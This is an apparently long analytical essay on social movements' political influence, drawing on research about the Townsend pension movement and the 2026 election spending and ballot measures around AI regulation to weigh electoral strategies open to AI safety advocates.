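|---|---|---|
| Petition or letters | Almost nothing, though the number of names suggests how many people care | Signing is cheap, so it says little about votes |
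| Rally | Some bad publicity, with a hint of how many people might join a campaign | The crowd may live in other districts |
| Endorsement of a rival | The votes, donations and volunteers that follow the endorsement | Few may follow it |
| Primary challenge | The official's nomination by her own party | It takes a plausible candidate and supporters who can vote in that primary |
| General election campaign to unseat | Her seat, and her party's hold on it | It has little force in a safe seat |
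| *Separately:* sanctions on an agency | Its budget, its powers, its head's job, or its decisions in court | Movements usually need a legislator, the president or a judge to impose them |
| *Separately:* disruption | The normal business of whoever it interrupts | Those people may have no say over the policy |

Most of these can also be made as offers. Volunteers who could work to unseat a legislator could also work to keep her in office, and the offer may influence her more than the threat if she is undecided.

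A campaign to unseat an official ranks highest because it also endangers the party's majority, which gives party leaders a reason to press the official to compromise. The ranking can vary by seat, however. Where one party always wins, the incumbent has much more to fear from a primary than from the general election. Access to nominations matters a great deal in any case. In research on the Christian Right that Amenta and colleagues review, differences in election results between states depended less on support for the movement than on how open the parties' nomination processes were to it.

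The electoral rows apply only to officials who want another term. President Trump, who can veto any AI bill, cannot constitutionally be elected again, so a movement would have to threaten something else he values, such as his party's prospects in 2028 or his reputation. An electoral threat is also weaker when the election is far off. A senator who won a six-year term in November 2026 is not up for reelection until 2032, when few voters will remember one vote on audits.

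Researchers distinguish protest that threatens, by withholding cooperation, from protest that persuades, by showing bystanders how much support a cause has. Protest that threatens can affect officials indirectly. Most civil rights protest in the early 1960s targeted local businesses, and Andrews and Gaby trace how the pressure reached Washington. The Kennedy administration first asked executives of national companies to desegregate voluntarily. When it decided this was not enough, it worked with the same executives to build support for a law. This depended on businesses that were losing from the conflict and that the administration listened to, so a blockade that inconveniences only commuters would not put pressure on Congress in the same way.

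### Counting the votes

A hypothetical House incumbent won her last election by 6,000 votes. A movement has 3,000 supporters in the district who voted for her and now promise to vote for her main opponent. Each switch takes one vote from her and gives one to the opponent, which narrows the margin by two. If all 3,000 switch, the margin disappears. If they stay home instead, she still wins by 3,000.

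If only half of the supporters who promise to switch their votes do so, the movement needs 6,000 of them to erase the same margin. In a seat won by 60,000 votes, the original 3,000 supporters pose no threat, because the official would still be 54,000 votes ahead even if all of them switched.

The supporters must also have voted for her before. If 2,400 of the 3,000 already vote for the other party, the movement can move only 600 votes, which would change the margin by at most 1,200. A group whose members mostly favour one party will therefore struggle to threaten the other in a general election, even if it is large.

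Now suppose that an industry group spends heavily to protect the incumbent and persuades 2,000 of the opponent's voters to switch to her. The expected margin grows by 4,000, to 10,000. The movement then needs 5,000 actual switches, or 10,000 supporters if half follow through. In general:

supporters needed = (M + B) ÷ 2f

M is the margin in the last election, B is the number of votes that opposing spending adds to it, and f is the share of supporters who follow through.

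This arithmetic assumes that the next margin will match the last one, but an incumbent can't be sure of that. Suppose she expects to win by 6,000 votes, with a bell-shaped distribution of possible margins and a standard deviation of 10,000. Her chance of winning is about 73%. If 1,500 voters switch to her opponent, it falls to about 62%, even though she still expects to win by 3,000. That loss of 11 percentage points is the S in the inequality, and it may well exceed what she would lose by supporting a modest bill. In the seat won by 60,000, the incumbent would still be practically certain to win after the same 1,500 switches.

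Opposing money can cancel this effect. If the industry group adds its 4,000 votes and 1,500 supporters still switch, her chance is about 76%, slightly better than if neither side had campaigned. The group could also threaten to spend against her if she concedes, which would raise C and give her a second reason to refuse, in addition to the group's support if she does. Writing about the civil rights movement in *Local Struggles* (2010), Luders similarly argues that targets consider what third parties are likely to do as well as what the movement does.

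### Small movements and technical demands

By this arithmetic, a small movement starts with weak sanctions, and AI safety advocates are probably in that position. The Townsend movement's 2.2 million members averaged about 5,000 in each of the 435 House districts. A movement of 60,000 would average about 138.

If those 60,000 people lived in ten districts, each district would have 6,000 of them, enough to frighten an incumbent in a close race. Concentration is therefore an advantage in competitive districts. Advocates who gather around AI companies and universities may well be in safe ones, since many big cities and university towns elect the same party every time. Even in competitive districts, ten worried representatives are a small part of a majority. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whose work Amenta and colleagues discuss, argues that long-term influence over Congress requires a wide geographical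 presence. Many newer advocacy organisations have a Washington office and a largely nominal membership, and they often lack that presence.

A threat is also harder to believe when the demand is technical, because supporters may disagree about whether to punish a legislator who claims to have met it. Any pensioner could tell whether a cheque for $200 had arrived, but few voters can tell whether an audit law gives inspectors enough access to an AI model, so a legislator can support a weak version and claim to have complied.

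Several things can partly substitute for numbers.

A movement can use money to advertise to voters who have never heard of it, as some AI campaign groups have tried to do. Money has the most effect in low-turnout primaries, where a few thousand votes may decide the result. But AI companies have more money, so a movement that relies on money alone is competing where its opponents are strongest.

Expertise works mainly by lowering C. A legislator risks less by supporting a bill if specialists have drafted it carefully and can answer the companies' objections. The Townsend movement was stronger in numbers than in expertise. Close to a million people joined within a short time, but its spokesmen gave Congress muddled testimony, as Amenta and colleagues note. Expertise alone, however, gives an adviser no way to punish an official who ignores the advice. It is most useful with officials who are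 already inclined to help, or when someone else supplies the pressure.

Allied groups can supply that pressure. Trade unions, churches and parents' organisations have members in many districts where AI safety advocates have almost none. Those members may care more about jobs or children's use of chatbots than about catastrophic risks, so an alliance will probably have to demand action on those too. The alliance also gives these groups a say in when to settle, and a union that wins protection for its members' jobs may drop the audit clause. When Wilson took up the franchise in Northern Ireland, the marchers gained a far more powerful source of pressure than a union, but they could not control what he would accept.

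The remaining option is to concentrate on a few pivotal seats. Since Senate Democrats will need four Republican votes for most bills, a campaign aimed at a handful of Republicans could matter more than a national one. A suitable target would be undecided on the bill, face a close election soon, and represent a state where the movement or its allies can sway voters. If no senator meets all three conditions, the movement has no serious electoral threat to make over that bill, and its money would do more good making a yes vote less politically damaging for the undecided senators.

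## What tests of the prescription have found

If the prescription is right, assertive action should win clearly more than limited protest when officials are unwilling to act, and the choice should matter less when they are friendly. A full test would compare both kinds of action in both contexts. Few studies come close to this, and most of those that do are about the Townsend movement and have Amenta as an author.

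### Old-age pensions in the states

The Social Security Act of 1935 created Old Age Assistance, under which the federal government matched what each state paid its elderly residents. Every state had such a programme by 1937, and until the 1950s it mattered more to old people's incomes than the insurance programme now called Social Security. Payments varied widely between states, so researchers could compare 48 governments that faced the same movement under the same federal law.

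*The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, the 1999 study, covers California, where the movement began. It combines a history of the state's pension politics with regressions and a "similar systems" comparison of cases that are alike in most respects. The movement's impact on state policy varied with the political context, which is consistent with the theory. But several things changed at once in California, and it is hard to isolate the effect of one movement's tactics in a single state under those conditions. In 1938, for instance, a rival campaign called "Ham and Eggs" won national attention with a proposal to pay elderly Californians $30 every Thursday.

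*Age for Leisure?*, the 2005 study, extended the work to state programmes across the country and to a 1939 Senate vote on pensions. Its regressions control for public opinion, which critics sometimes consider the real cause of policies that movements take credit for. States spent significantly more on the elderly when legislators endorsed by the movement were in office, and senators' votes depended partly on the movement's electoral action. This is good evidence that electoral work influenced policy. Under the prescription, such work should also be more effective in some political conditions than in others, and the study used a second method to examine combinations of strategy and conditions.

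Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They score every state on every condition, group the states that share a combination, and keep the combinations in which nearly all the states have the outcome. They then drop conditions that make no difference. In "crisp" QCA, a state either has a condition or lacks it. In "fuzzy" QCA, it gets a score from 0 to 1 on each condition, and its score for a combination is the lowest of its scores on the conditions involved. For example, a state with 0.9 for mobilisation and 0.6 for assertive action scores 0.6 for the combination.

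If x is a state's score for the combination and y its score for the outcome, two figures describe the fit:

consistency = Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ y

High consistency means that states with the combination nearly always have the outcome, and high coverage means that most states with the outcome have the combination.

Amenta and Elliott (2019), in *What Drives Progressive Policy?*, repeated the 2005 QCA, found that its results mostly held up, and then ran a more detailed version. The earlier analysis had averaged pensions over 1936–49, while the new one looked separately at the first and last three years. For 1936–38 they used these measures:

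- **Generous pensions:** payments clearly above what a state's income and share of elderly people would predict. Seventeen states qualified.
- **Mobilisation:** more than 30 Townsend Clubs per congressional district.
- **Assertive action:** more than 15% of the state's congressional delegation elected in 1936 with the movement's endorsement.
- **Democratic government:** a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers for more than 30% of the period.
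- **Strong bureaucracy:** labour commissioners with a long-standing power to make rules.
- **Public support:** answers to a 1938 Gallup poll on how large pensions should be, adjusted for state income.
- **Obstacles:** the voting restrictions of the 11 former Confederate states, or parties that ran on patronage, meaning jobs and favours for supporters.

They found four combinations that went with generous pensions. All four require the absence of obstacles.

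| Other conditions | States | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bureaucracy, little assertive action | Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Nevada, New Hampshire | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Strong bureaucracy, Democratic government, weak public support | Arizona, Idaho, Utah, Washington | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| No Democratic government, assertive action, strong public support | Maine, Minnesota, Oregon | 0.85 | 0.17 |
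| No Democratic government, assertive action, high mobilisation | California, Maine, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota, Wisconsin | 0.86 | 0.34 |

The bottom two rows give the best available evidence for the prescription. In seven states where Democrats did not control the government, assertive action coincided with generous pensions.

The top two rows give weaker support to the other half of the prescription, which says that limited protest is enough when officials are friendly. Neither row requires a mobilised movement, so friendly agencies and Democratic governments may have raised pensions in those cases without any help from the Townsend Clubs.

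Even the bottom rows need some caution, because a government that Democrats did not control was not necessarily hostile. In 1937 and 1938 Wisconsin had a Progressive Party governor and Minnesota had a Farmer-Labor one, and both parties were on the left. These two states provide little evidence about what happens when a movement threatens officials who oppose it.

The measure of assertive action is also indirect. Members of Congress did not set state pensions, so a governor had to infer from House races what the movement might do to him. The measure counts victories rather than effort, and a movement can raise its count by endorsing candidates who would have won anyway. An earlier study by Amenta and two colleagues did find that Townsend mobilisation helped endorsed candidates win, so the endorsements probably had some effect. The measure can also miss assertive action. In Colorado in 1936,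 the National Annuity League won a ballot initiative guaranteeing people over 60 at least $45 a month. Few tactics are more assertive than writing a law and winning a vote on it, yet the table lists Colorado as a state with little assertive action.

Finally, six conditions allow 64 combinations, but there were only 48 states. Twelve combinations met the standard for generosity, and they contained 14 states in total, so most of them rest on a single state. Amenta and Elliott report that moving the cut-off points changed little, which helps, but an error in classifying one government could still affect the result.

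The results for 1947–49 give less support for using assertive action against unfriendly officials, because no combination shows it winning generous pensions from a government that Democrats did not control. Eleven of the 17 early leaders were still generous, and three of the four combinations pair early generosity with a mobilised movement, which suggests that organised members help to protect a benefit once it exists. The fourth combination does not require early generosity, but it contains only Oklahoma and its consistency is just 0.67. Oklahoma had assertive action (this time measured by ballot initiatives), mobilisation, public support and a Democratic government.

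### How the movement fared in Washington

At the national level, the Townsend movement had a failure in a favorable political context. The 1934 elections had brought many northern Democrats into Congress, Roosevelt had his own pension bill, and the movement was growing quickly. The prescription for that situation is to show support and press allies for a better bill.

Townsend's leaders opposed Roosevelt's bill and demanded their own plan. Historians have often argued that by challenging the president they wasted their influence and shut themselves out of the legislative process. They were also badly equipped to take part in that process. According to Amenta and colleagues, the movement's Washington lobbyists and electoral strategists had too few staff and were often at odds with the leaders who recruited members. Congress rejected the Townsend legislation and passed the Social Security Act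 in August 1935.

If the movement had backed the bill, it might have been able to bargain for a larger federal match. Amenta's own history credits the movement with much more influence than those historians do, so "squandered" may be too strong. Still, the episode is a clear case of a movement fighting the officials most likely to help it. AI safety advocates would repeat the mistake in 2027 if they campaigned against a Democratic bill on mandatory audits because it did not include a pause.

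By 1939 the political context was worse. Many Townsend-endorsed candidates won seats in Congress in the 1938 elections, but the Democrats lost ground and a coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats took control. Pensions returned to the agenda anyway. The administration partly blamed a recession on payroll taxes that workers were paying before anyone received benefits, and Republicans wanted to stop those taxes from rising. A Senate bill proposed pensions of $40 a month, about twice the average payment and close to what the median voter favoured. The bill failed, but Congress raised the amount it would match to $20 a month per person.

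The prescription predicts roughly this result, a modest improvement to an existing programme, when an unfriendly Congress is under electoral pressure. But Republicans and the administration both had their own reasons to reopen the law, so the movement was not solely responsible. Some senators may also have voted for the $40 bill because they expected it to fail, which let them win the movement's goodwill at little risk.

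The movement did badly in the 1940s. After an even more conservative coalition took power in Congress in 1943, the movement turned to the states, but Republicans had regained most northern legislatures and its pension initiatives failed. The large increase in Social Security came in 1950, after voters had elected President Harry Truman and a Democratic Congress. Despite more than a decade of electoral experience, the movement could not win much from hostile governments, and its constituency gained most after friendlier ones took office.

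According to Amenta's history, the movement's arguments hardly changed during these years but its influence varied greatly, so the quality of its arguments is unlikely to explain the variation.

Assertive action also had drawbacks that don't show up in pension amounts. *Social Movements and “Social Security”* (2023, corresponding author Amenta) examines six episodes in which the movement had broad influence over legislation, and whether it also shaped the ideas in the laws and the way national news media explained them. Sometimes it did, sometimes it had no such influence, and sometimes its actions backfired. A movement can therefore win a larger benefit for its members and still lose the argument about why they deserve it. That could matter a great deal for AI. For example, Congress might require companies to report accidents while the press presents the law as a measure against foreign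 hackers. Advocates who later asked for audits would then have to start over in arguing that models are unsafe.

### What the 2010 count can show

The wider literature at first appears to support political mediation strongly. Amenta and colleagues collected the 45 articles on movements' political effects published between 2001 and 2009 in the four leading general sociology journals and in *Mobilization*, the main specialist journal. These articles covered 54 movements or movement organisations.

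| Finding | Movements |
|---|---|
| At least one positive effect | 50 of 54 |
| Strong or moderate influence | 38 of 54 |
| Weak influence | 12 of 54 |
| No influence or a negative one | 4 of 54 |
| Positive effect that depended on something else | 47 of 50 |
| … on the partisan context | 18 |
| … on the movement's tactics | 11 |
| … on the stage of the legislative process | 6 |

The figure of 47 out of 50 supports the idea that a movement's influence is conditional, and makes it hard to believe that any one tactic works everywhere. But the prescription is a much stronger claim about which conditions matter and what movements should do about them.

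The difference is easier to see in an equation. Let A be 1 if a movement uses assertive action and 0 if it uses limited protest, and let H be 1 if officials are hostile and 0 if they are friendly. Then:

chance of winning = a + bA + cH + d(A × H)

If the prescription is right, switching to assertive action substantially raises a movement's chance of winning when officials are hostile, and helps more then than when they are friendly. A study can find that a movement's size or protests matter more under friendly governments without estimating how the effect of switching differs between friendly and hostile officials.

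Studies of partisan context typically find that mobilisation works better when the political alignment is favourable. Other research in the review also finds that non-conservative movements have more impact when Democrats hold more seats. An advocate could reasonably conclude from these findings that she should save her money until allies are in office. The findings are also consistent with the prescription, which is to escalate now to make up for the lack of allies.

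The 11 findings on tactics do not settle it either. Some concern variety, such as the finding that the civil rights movement gained from having many organisations with different tactics. This fits the prescription, but it also fits the simpler idea that a movement that tries several tactics is more likely to find one that works.

Amenta and colleagues write that researchers have often claimed that electoral action is influential but have rarely shown it. The exceptions they cite are Amenta's own studies of the pension movement. Only one of the 45 articles examined a movement's effect on elections, and it was the study in which the Ku Klux Klan's framing hurt the Klan.

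### Tests on other movements

McAdam and Su (2002) followed the Vietnam protests over time and attributed the protests' small effect to the difficulty of threatening elites while persuading the public. This difficulty poses a problem for any theory that ranks tactics by how threatening they are. If a stronger threat reduces public support for a movement, more assertive action could leave the movement no better off. However, military policy is unusually hard to influence, so the war is a severe test.

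Soule and Olzak (2004) modelled when states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. Amenta and colleagues list this article as one of only two that looked for interactions and found no significant ones. That counts only mildly against the theory, because interactions are harder to detect than simple effects, and a study of a few dozen state decisions can easily miss a real one.

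The other article is by the political sociologist Marco Giugni, who studied American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995. His work is the most serious challenge to the prescription because he also proposed a rival version of political mediation, in which a movement changes policy only when it has allies in power and favourable public opinion at the same time. A later study by Giugni and Yamasaki found this pattern in Italy, where the ecology and antinuclear movements of the 1980s had influence when they had both. If Giugni is right, a movement that escalates against a hostile government mostly wastes its effort.

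Amenta and Elliott tested Giugni's version on the pension data and considered it supported, but the table of states suggests otherwise. Public support is part of one of the movement's routes to generous pensions, but that route applies to states that Democrats did not control, and Giugni's model requires an allied government.

One explanation is that pensioners were an unusually easy group to win for, because they were numerous, they voted, and few people disliked them. Amenta and Elliott caution against generalising too quickly, partly because the constituency was sympathetic. AI safety advocacy is arguably closer to campaigning against nuclear power than to campaigning for pensions, since both ask the state to restrain a technology that governments value, on behalf of people who may never notice that they benefited. Advocates should probably give Giugni's less hopeful results more weight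 than their small number would warrant.

Cress and Snow (2000) compared organisations of homeless people across American cities. Because homeless people have little electoral power, these cases are better suited to studying disruption than electoral threats. The most important test of the prescription here is whether disruption worked better in cities where the homeless had no allies in office. If it worked mainly where they had allies, the prescription would be backwards, at least for disruptive tactics. Amenta and colleagues emphasise the finding that a group had to define the problem convincingly and propose a credible solution to influence policy.

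Other studies suggest that movements are often strong where their strength does little to change policy. According to one analysis, the campaign for women's suffrage had no effect in the states where it was mobilised, because the conditions that helped it recruit did not help it persuade legislators. In another case, Asian American, Latino and American Indian organisations did little to obtain federal affirmative action rules, but their groups still received the benefits. White ethnic organisations lobbied for the same benefits but failed because of how officials perceived them.

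Research since 2015 has added little on hostile governments. The Kennedy administration, which Andrews and Gaby studied, was far less hostile than some officials the civil rights movement faced. The Northern Irish ministers in Turner and De Fazio's study were unwilling to act, but threats from London helped get them to act, and few movements can bring about such threats. The 2019 pension study remains the closest recent test, but it re-examines the movement from which Amenta developed the theory.

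### Why the results are hard to interpret

The prescription is hard to test mainly because movements choose their own tactics. If they save threats for hostile officials, threats will look less effective than they are. But movements also prefer campaigns they can win, which makes threats look more effective.

Suppose 20 states have unfriendly governments. In ten of them, voters like the idea of pensions, and a generous law passes 40% of the time whether or not the movement campaigns. In the other ten, voters are less enthusiastic, and a law passes 10% of the time, again with or without a campaign. The movement campaigns in eight of the first group and two of the second. On average, 34% of the states with a campaign will pass a law, compared with 16% of those without one. The campaigns will seem to have doubled the success rate, even though they had no effect.

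A researcher can correct for this if she can measure what voters wanted. Unlike much of the literature, the pension studies include such a measure, but it comes from the 1938 Gallup poll, which had about 3,000 respondents, or an average of about 62 per state. A percentage from a sample that small has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the correction can remove only part of the bias. The poll was also taken near the end of the 1936–38 period, when a generous state pension might already have changed people's ideas of what a pension should be.

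A movement could avoid this problem by listing legislators in similar seats, campaigning in a random half of those seats, and comparing how the two groups of legislators vote. But few organisations would want to leave a promising target alone, and the groups would be small. With 20 legislators in each, a campaign that doubled support from 20% to 40% would usually fail to produce a statistically significant difference.

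Researchers also choose which movements to study. Of the 54 movements in the 2010 count, 31 belonged to five of the six families that received the most newspaper coverage in the twentieth century, including 22 from black civil rights and feminism. Size seems to affect the results. Of the 24 labour, black civil rights and feminist cases, 3 (12.5%) showed weak or no influence. Of the other 30, 13 (43%) showed weak, no or negative influence.

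Authors then choose which results to submit, and journals choose which to print. Nobody knows how many studies of movements found no effect and went unpublished. For illustration, suppose 56% of all cases studied show a positive effect and these cases are ten times as likely to be published as the rest. About 93% of published cases would then be positive, which is the share in the 2010 count.

The standard for a positive case was also lenient, because one positive relationship was enough. A researcher who tests five independent measures of a movement at the usual 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one significant result by luck. Someone who tests interactions with party control, public opinion, timing and tactics in turn also has a good chance of finding, by luck, that influence depends on one of them.

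Even so, the pension movement appears to have influenced policy. The regressions, the QCA and the legislative history all support that conclusion, and they would not all fail for the same reason. There is quite good evidence that large movements can affect policy, but much less that escalation is the right response to hostile officials, and that evidence comes mainly from a handful of states in the late 1930s.

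### What a small movement can learn from this

The movement in those states was very large. Amenta and Elliott put the movement at about 1.5 million members in 8,000 clubs in early 1936, fewer than the 2.2 million in some other accounts. At about 190 members per club, a state at their threshold for high mobilisation had roughly 5,600 members in each congressional district. That is about 40 times the average per district for a national movement of 60,000 people.

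Their threshold for assertive action is also high. In a state with 20 House members, a movement would have to endorse four winners to exceed 15%. AI safety advocates might reach that number by endorsing popular incumbents, but few legislators would believe they owed their seats to the movement.

One of the four routes to generous pensions combines assertive action with strong public support and does not require high mobilisation, so a small movement with a popular cause might hope to follow it. But Maine and Oregon, which fit this route, also fit the one with high mobilisation. Only Minnesota fits this route alone, and it had a Farmer-Labor governor, so it would be unwise to plan a campaign around its example.

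The research is more encouraging about modest goals. Amenta and colleagues conclude that putting an issue on the agenda or adding to an existing policy seems to require few special conditions. Environmental protest through conventional channels, for example, influenced congressional hearings, which tend to precede action on policy. AI safety advocates already have hearings, so their most achievable next step is probably to add to something the government already does, such as by turning the voluntary practices for handling AI incidents into a legal duty to report them. A licensing system for advanced models would need a new agency, new powers and a willing majority, and no study of a movement this small gives much reason to expect that threats alone could produce them.

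## Using elections against unwilling officials

Elections are the model's main form of assertive action because they put politicians' jobs at risk. In the United States, a movement usually has to work through the existing parties. Amenta and Young argue that winner-take-all voting makes it hard for a challenger to form a party, or even plausibly threaten to. In Gamson's sample of American challengers, none of the five new parties won benefits for its constituents, and four collapsed.

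A movement that tries to influence existing candidates has to decide whether to help friends or punish opponents, whether to act in primaries or general elections, and whether to stay on good terms with both parties. In some places it can also bypass candidates and put a law to the voters. Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily in the 2026 elections, and those elections provide some evidence on all of these choices.

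### Who spent the money

Most of the money came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to federal filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

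Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it goes to elections. Smaller groups on the same side include You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

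Sataua puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Other figures for the two main networks add up to more than that. Public First spent over $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Part of the difference is spending on state races, such as the over $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

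Advocates of regulation therefore had about as much campaign money as the industry's main network, which is unusual for a challenger. But they had few members. An endorsement from the Townsend movement might bring a candidate thousands of votes from club members in the district, whereas a super PAC mostly buys advertisements aimed at strangers. So the pension studies are weak evidence about whether campaigns like Public First's can succeed.

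### Helping friends or punishing opponents

American movements have often done both, choosing their friends and enemies by voting records or campaign promises, as Amenta and colleagues describe.

Punishing one opponent can frighten many others, so the tactic appeals to a group that cannot afford to fight in every district. The AI groups had a recent example in Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, many people credit Fairshake's spending that year with producing the most pro-crypto Congress ever.

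But the tactic depends on winning. When Brown ran again in 2026, Fairshake spent about $64 million to stop him, but he won 50% to 45%. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that much of Fairshake's influence came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid.

Supporting friendly candidates is safer than opposing unwilling officials, but it may gain a group less. Leading the Future spread its money widely, often in safe seats, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which means giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve the group's win record. A legislator who would have won anyway has little reason to feel indebted. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the top beneficiaries of Leading the Future's spending,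 has called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, the Republican it supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

AI safety advocates can reduce this risk by backing people who have already made sacrifices for the cause. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, the architects of two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Advocates probably won't need to threaten either of them, and both can help draft a federal bill.

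### The primary against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries because it thought money there did more to build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on transparency in AI development. He ran for the House in New York's 12th District, a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, partly on advertisements about his past job at the data company Palantir. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and You Can Push Back added $3.3 million. On 23 June he lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%.

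The industry's money may not have caused this result. Lasher was the favourite throughout, with endorsements from the district's long-serving representative, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, and at least $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, though Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, but in May polls the gap was four points or less, and he led in some. The attacks brought him national press coverage and provoked much of the spending on his behalf, so they may have helped him.

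The effect of the money spent supporting Bores is equally hard to judge. Pro-safety groups spent well over twice as much as Leading the Future and he still lost, but he might have done worse without their spending.

Lasher's win did not give the industry a dependable ally either. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. Advocates who want to unseat a legislator in a primary should check what the likely replacement would do on the same bill.

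Bores's defeat did not obviously frighten other candidates either, since dozens of Democrats won in November on anti-tech platforms. Some candidates may have kept quiet about AI because of what happened to him, but their silence would be hard to detect. The contest also cost Leading the Future a second $25 million donation from Brockman, who backed out after protests from OpenAI employees.

### What happened in November

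Both networks largely avoided close general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested ones. The table shows six of the close races they did spend on, though some of that money went to the primaries.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
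| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) won, about 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
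| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First; $977,000 for Rutinel (D) from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Industry support may have hurt Graham in South Carolina, but the result cannot show by how much. The case for an AI effect looks stronger there than in other races, because Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline" and the state swung about 22 points to Andrews after President Trump carried it by 18 in 2024. But Democrats gained almost everywhere, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. The seat also already looked in danger when the allied group, Building the Future, began backing Graham in the final weeks, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*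 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Most Republicans backed by either the AI industry or advocates of regulation lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). If voters had mainly been punishing the industry's allies, the Republicans backed by advocates of regulation should have done better than those backed by the industry. In Florida's 25th District, the industry backed a Democrat, and he won. With so few races the comparison proves little, but it suggests that party mattered more than AI money did.

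The networks' overall records are even less informative because Leading the Future's candidates ran in safer seats. They won 85% of their races, while Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59%.

### Agreement and salience

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNN poll in September, more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

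These polls measure agreement, not salience, which is whether voters would change their vote over an issue. Without salience, an official faces no electoral sanction, because people who disapprove of her position on AI would not change their vote over it.

Suppose 150,000 people voted for a House member at the last election. Of these, 70% want compulsory audits of AI developers, but only 1% of that group would switch to her opponent if she opposed audits, so she would lose 1,050 votes. Another 20% of her voters are against audits, perhaps because they work in the industry or invest in it, and 5% of them would switch if she supported audits, so she would lose 1,500 votes. She therefore keeps more votes by opposing audits, even though supporters of audits outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

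Evidence on the salience of AI is mixed. The exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor suggests high salience. But a Democrat who is furious about data centers and always votes Democratic can truthfully give that answer, and no Republican incumbent has lost a vote as a result. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter article published just before the election, said that polls did not yet show voters ranking AI high among the issues that decide their votes. The two findings are compatible because voters can call AI a major issue and still rank other issues above it.

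In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of adults said they disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes or communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). This is closer to what an incumbent needs to know because it measures opinions of politicians, though people often vote for politicians they dislike in some respect.

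None of these questions was about audits, licensing or incident reports. Before threatening a legislator with electoral defeat, advocates could ask her past voters whether they would support her opponent if she voted against an audit bill. They could ask the same question about taxes and health care for comparison. People overstate how readily they would switch, so the comparison between issues would be more useful than the raw percentage.

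### Ballot initiatives

Where the law allows it, a movement can collect signatures to put a measure on the ballot without a legislator's consent. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts put the number of successful measures at 43 or 44. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Citizens rather than elected officials initiated more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

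Many of the measures are fairly narrow. Several apply only to facilities above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects already approved. The measures also don't regulate AI models. A town can refuse to host a data center, but it has no practical way to audit a model that a company trains elsewhere.

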